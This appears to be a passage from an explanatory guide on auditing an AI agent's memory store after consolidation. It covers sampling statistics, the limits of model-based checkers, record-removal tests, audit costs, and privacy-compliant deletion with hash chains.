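(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 11% to 21%. Rating four times as many records would roughly halve its width, giving 13% to 18% if the share stayed the same. The formula assumes that the records are independent. If thirty records repeat the same lesson, they are closer to one observation than thirty, so the true uncertainty is larger.

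The fifth step resembles the test-retest method from memory research, except that the auditor can also compare both versions with a log. Suppose 40 of the 200 records are unsupported after a dream, up from 30. If the auditor had drawn a fresh sample from the new store, this rise from 15% to 20% could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 7 percentage points.

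Following the same records gives a clearer answer. Suppose 12 sound records became unsupported and 2 unsupported ones became sound. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The auditor would have good evidence that the dream damaged more of these records than it repaired.

A dream can also merge or drop records, so the auditor has to find out what happened to each one. The auditor should count any sound record that disappears as a loss, because otherwise a dream that emptied the store would get a perfect score.

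### Why a weak checker misleads

Having a model do the rating would be much cheaper. Suppose the model catches 23% of bad records and wrongly flags 9% of good ones, which are the error rates of Qwen's most detailed check in the DerivAudit study. In a store where 20% of the records are bad, it would flag

0.20 × 0.23 + 0.80 × 0.09 = 0.118

or about 12% of all records. In a store with no bad records at all, it would flag 9%. Someone who knew only the 12% might think that this was the share of bad records, or compare it with the 9% and conclude that the two stores were almost equally good. Even among the flagged records, about 61% would be sound.

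If the auditor knows the checker's error rates, there is a correction:

share of bad records = (share flagged − 0.09) ÷ (0.23 − 0.09)

With 11.8% flagged, this correction gives the right answer, 20%. But dividing by such a small number magnifies chance variation. In a sample of 200 records, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which the correction increases to 32, so the estimate would be 20% with a range from 0% to 52%. To get within 5 points, the auditor would need about 8,200 records, and the checker's error rates would have to be exactly right for this store. Reliable human raters could get about the same precision from 200 records.

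A model could still help by finding the relevant passages in long transcripts, as long as a person makes the judgment.

### Removing a record

The first five steps test whether records match the logs. To find out whether a record helps the agent, the auditor can make two copies of the store, delete the record from one, and run the same tasks with each. The copies should be read-only during the runs so that the agent doesn't add new notes. The best tasks are those in which the agent previously opened the record. The tasks should run on a test copy of the customer's systems so that the audit doesn't send real invoices.

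The auditor needs to run each task repeatedly with both copies, because an agent can fail by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time with a record and 80% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 290 runs with each copy. Testing every record in a large store would take too many runs, so it makes sense to test the records that agents read most often or that did not match the log.

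A record may also appear harmless in this test because another record repeats its advice. For example, after deleting "The export tool is unreliable", the auditor should look for "Copy supplier lists row by row".

### What an audit costs

Human judgment is probably the largest expense. If two people spend 20 minutes each on every log, 200 records take about 133 hours. Storing text is cheap by comparison. Anthropic charges for dreams by the amount of text the model processes, so the cost rises roughly with the number and length of the sessions. Carefully reviewing the new store adds to that cost.

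A company could reduce the work by auditing small samples regularly. It could also check new records within the first 30 days, while their earlier versions are certain to exist.

### Keeping logs and deleting data

Raters would have to read raw logs, which may expose personal details such as the customers' names, addresses and bank details in the transcript of an invoice export. A company can limit this exposure by hiding personal details before rating begins, but it may also hide something that explains the failure.

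Some organizations can't use Anthropic's managed agents for their most sensitive data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the service doesn't qualify for the company's arrangement for health data under the US law HIPAA. It also doesn't qualify for the company's promise to store no prompts or responses, unless the customer hosts the sessions and keeps the transcripts itself. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the contents for up to two years. Anthropic also offers a simpler memory tool that qualifies for both arrangements. The customer stores those memories and decides how long to keep them, but also has to arrange for a version history.

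People can ask a company to delete data about them, and in many places the law often requires it to comply. Deleting the original message may not be enough. Deleting a Slack message doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it, according to the documentation for Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that works inside Slack. Ding and colleagues found the same gap in research systems, where deletion often removes one copy of a fact but leaves summaries based on it.

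For a managed agent that has dreamed, one customer's details could be in all of these places:

- the session transcript
- the memory that the agent wrote from it
- earlier versions of that memory
- the store that the dream produced
- the original store, which the dream left intact
- any copies that the company exported for an audit

Several features on this list make an audit possible. Anthropic lets customers redact an old version of a document, which blanks its text and hash but keeps the record of who made the change and when. They can't redact the current version until they have replaced or deleted it.

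Deleting an entry also breaks a simple hash chain, because an auditor can't recalculate the entry's hash without its text. One solution is to hash each entry separately and build the chain from those hashes. The company can then delete an entry's text, keep its hash, and still prove that the rest of the log is unchanged. A hash of something short, such as a phone number, can still reveal it, since anyone could hash every possible number until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the text.

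If the company deletes the only log behind a lesson at a customer's request, nobody can check the lesson again. The company can sometimes keep an extract without personal data. For log 0412, the time, the command and the error message would be enough. Otherwise, the lesson should at least carry a note that its source is gone, so that later readers don't assume it can still be verified.
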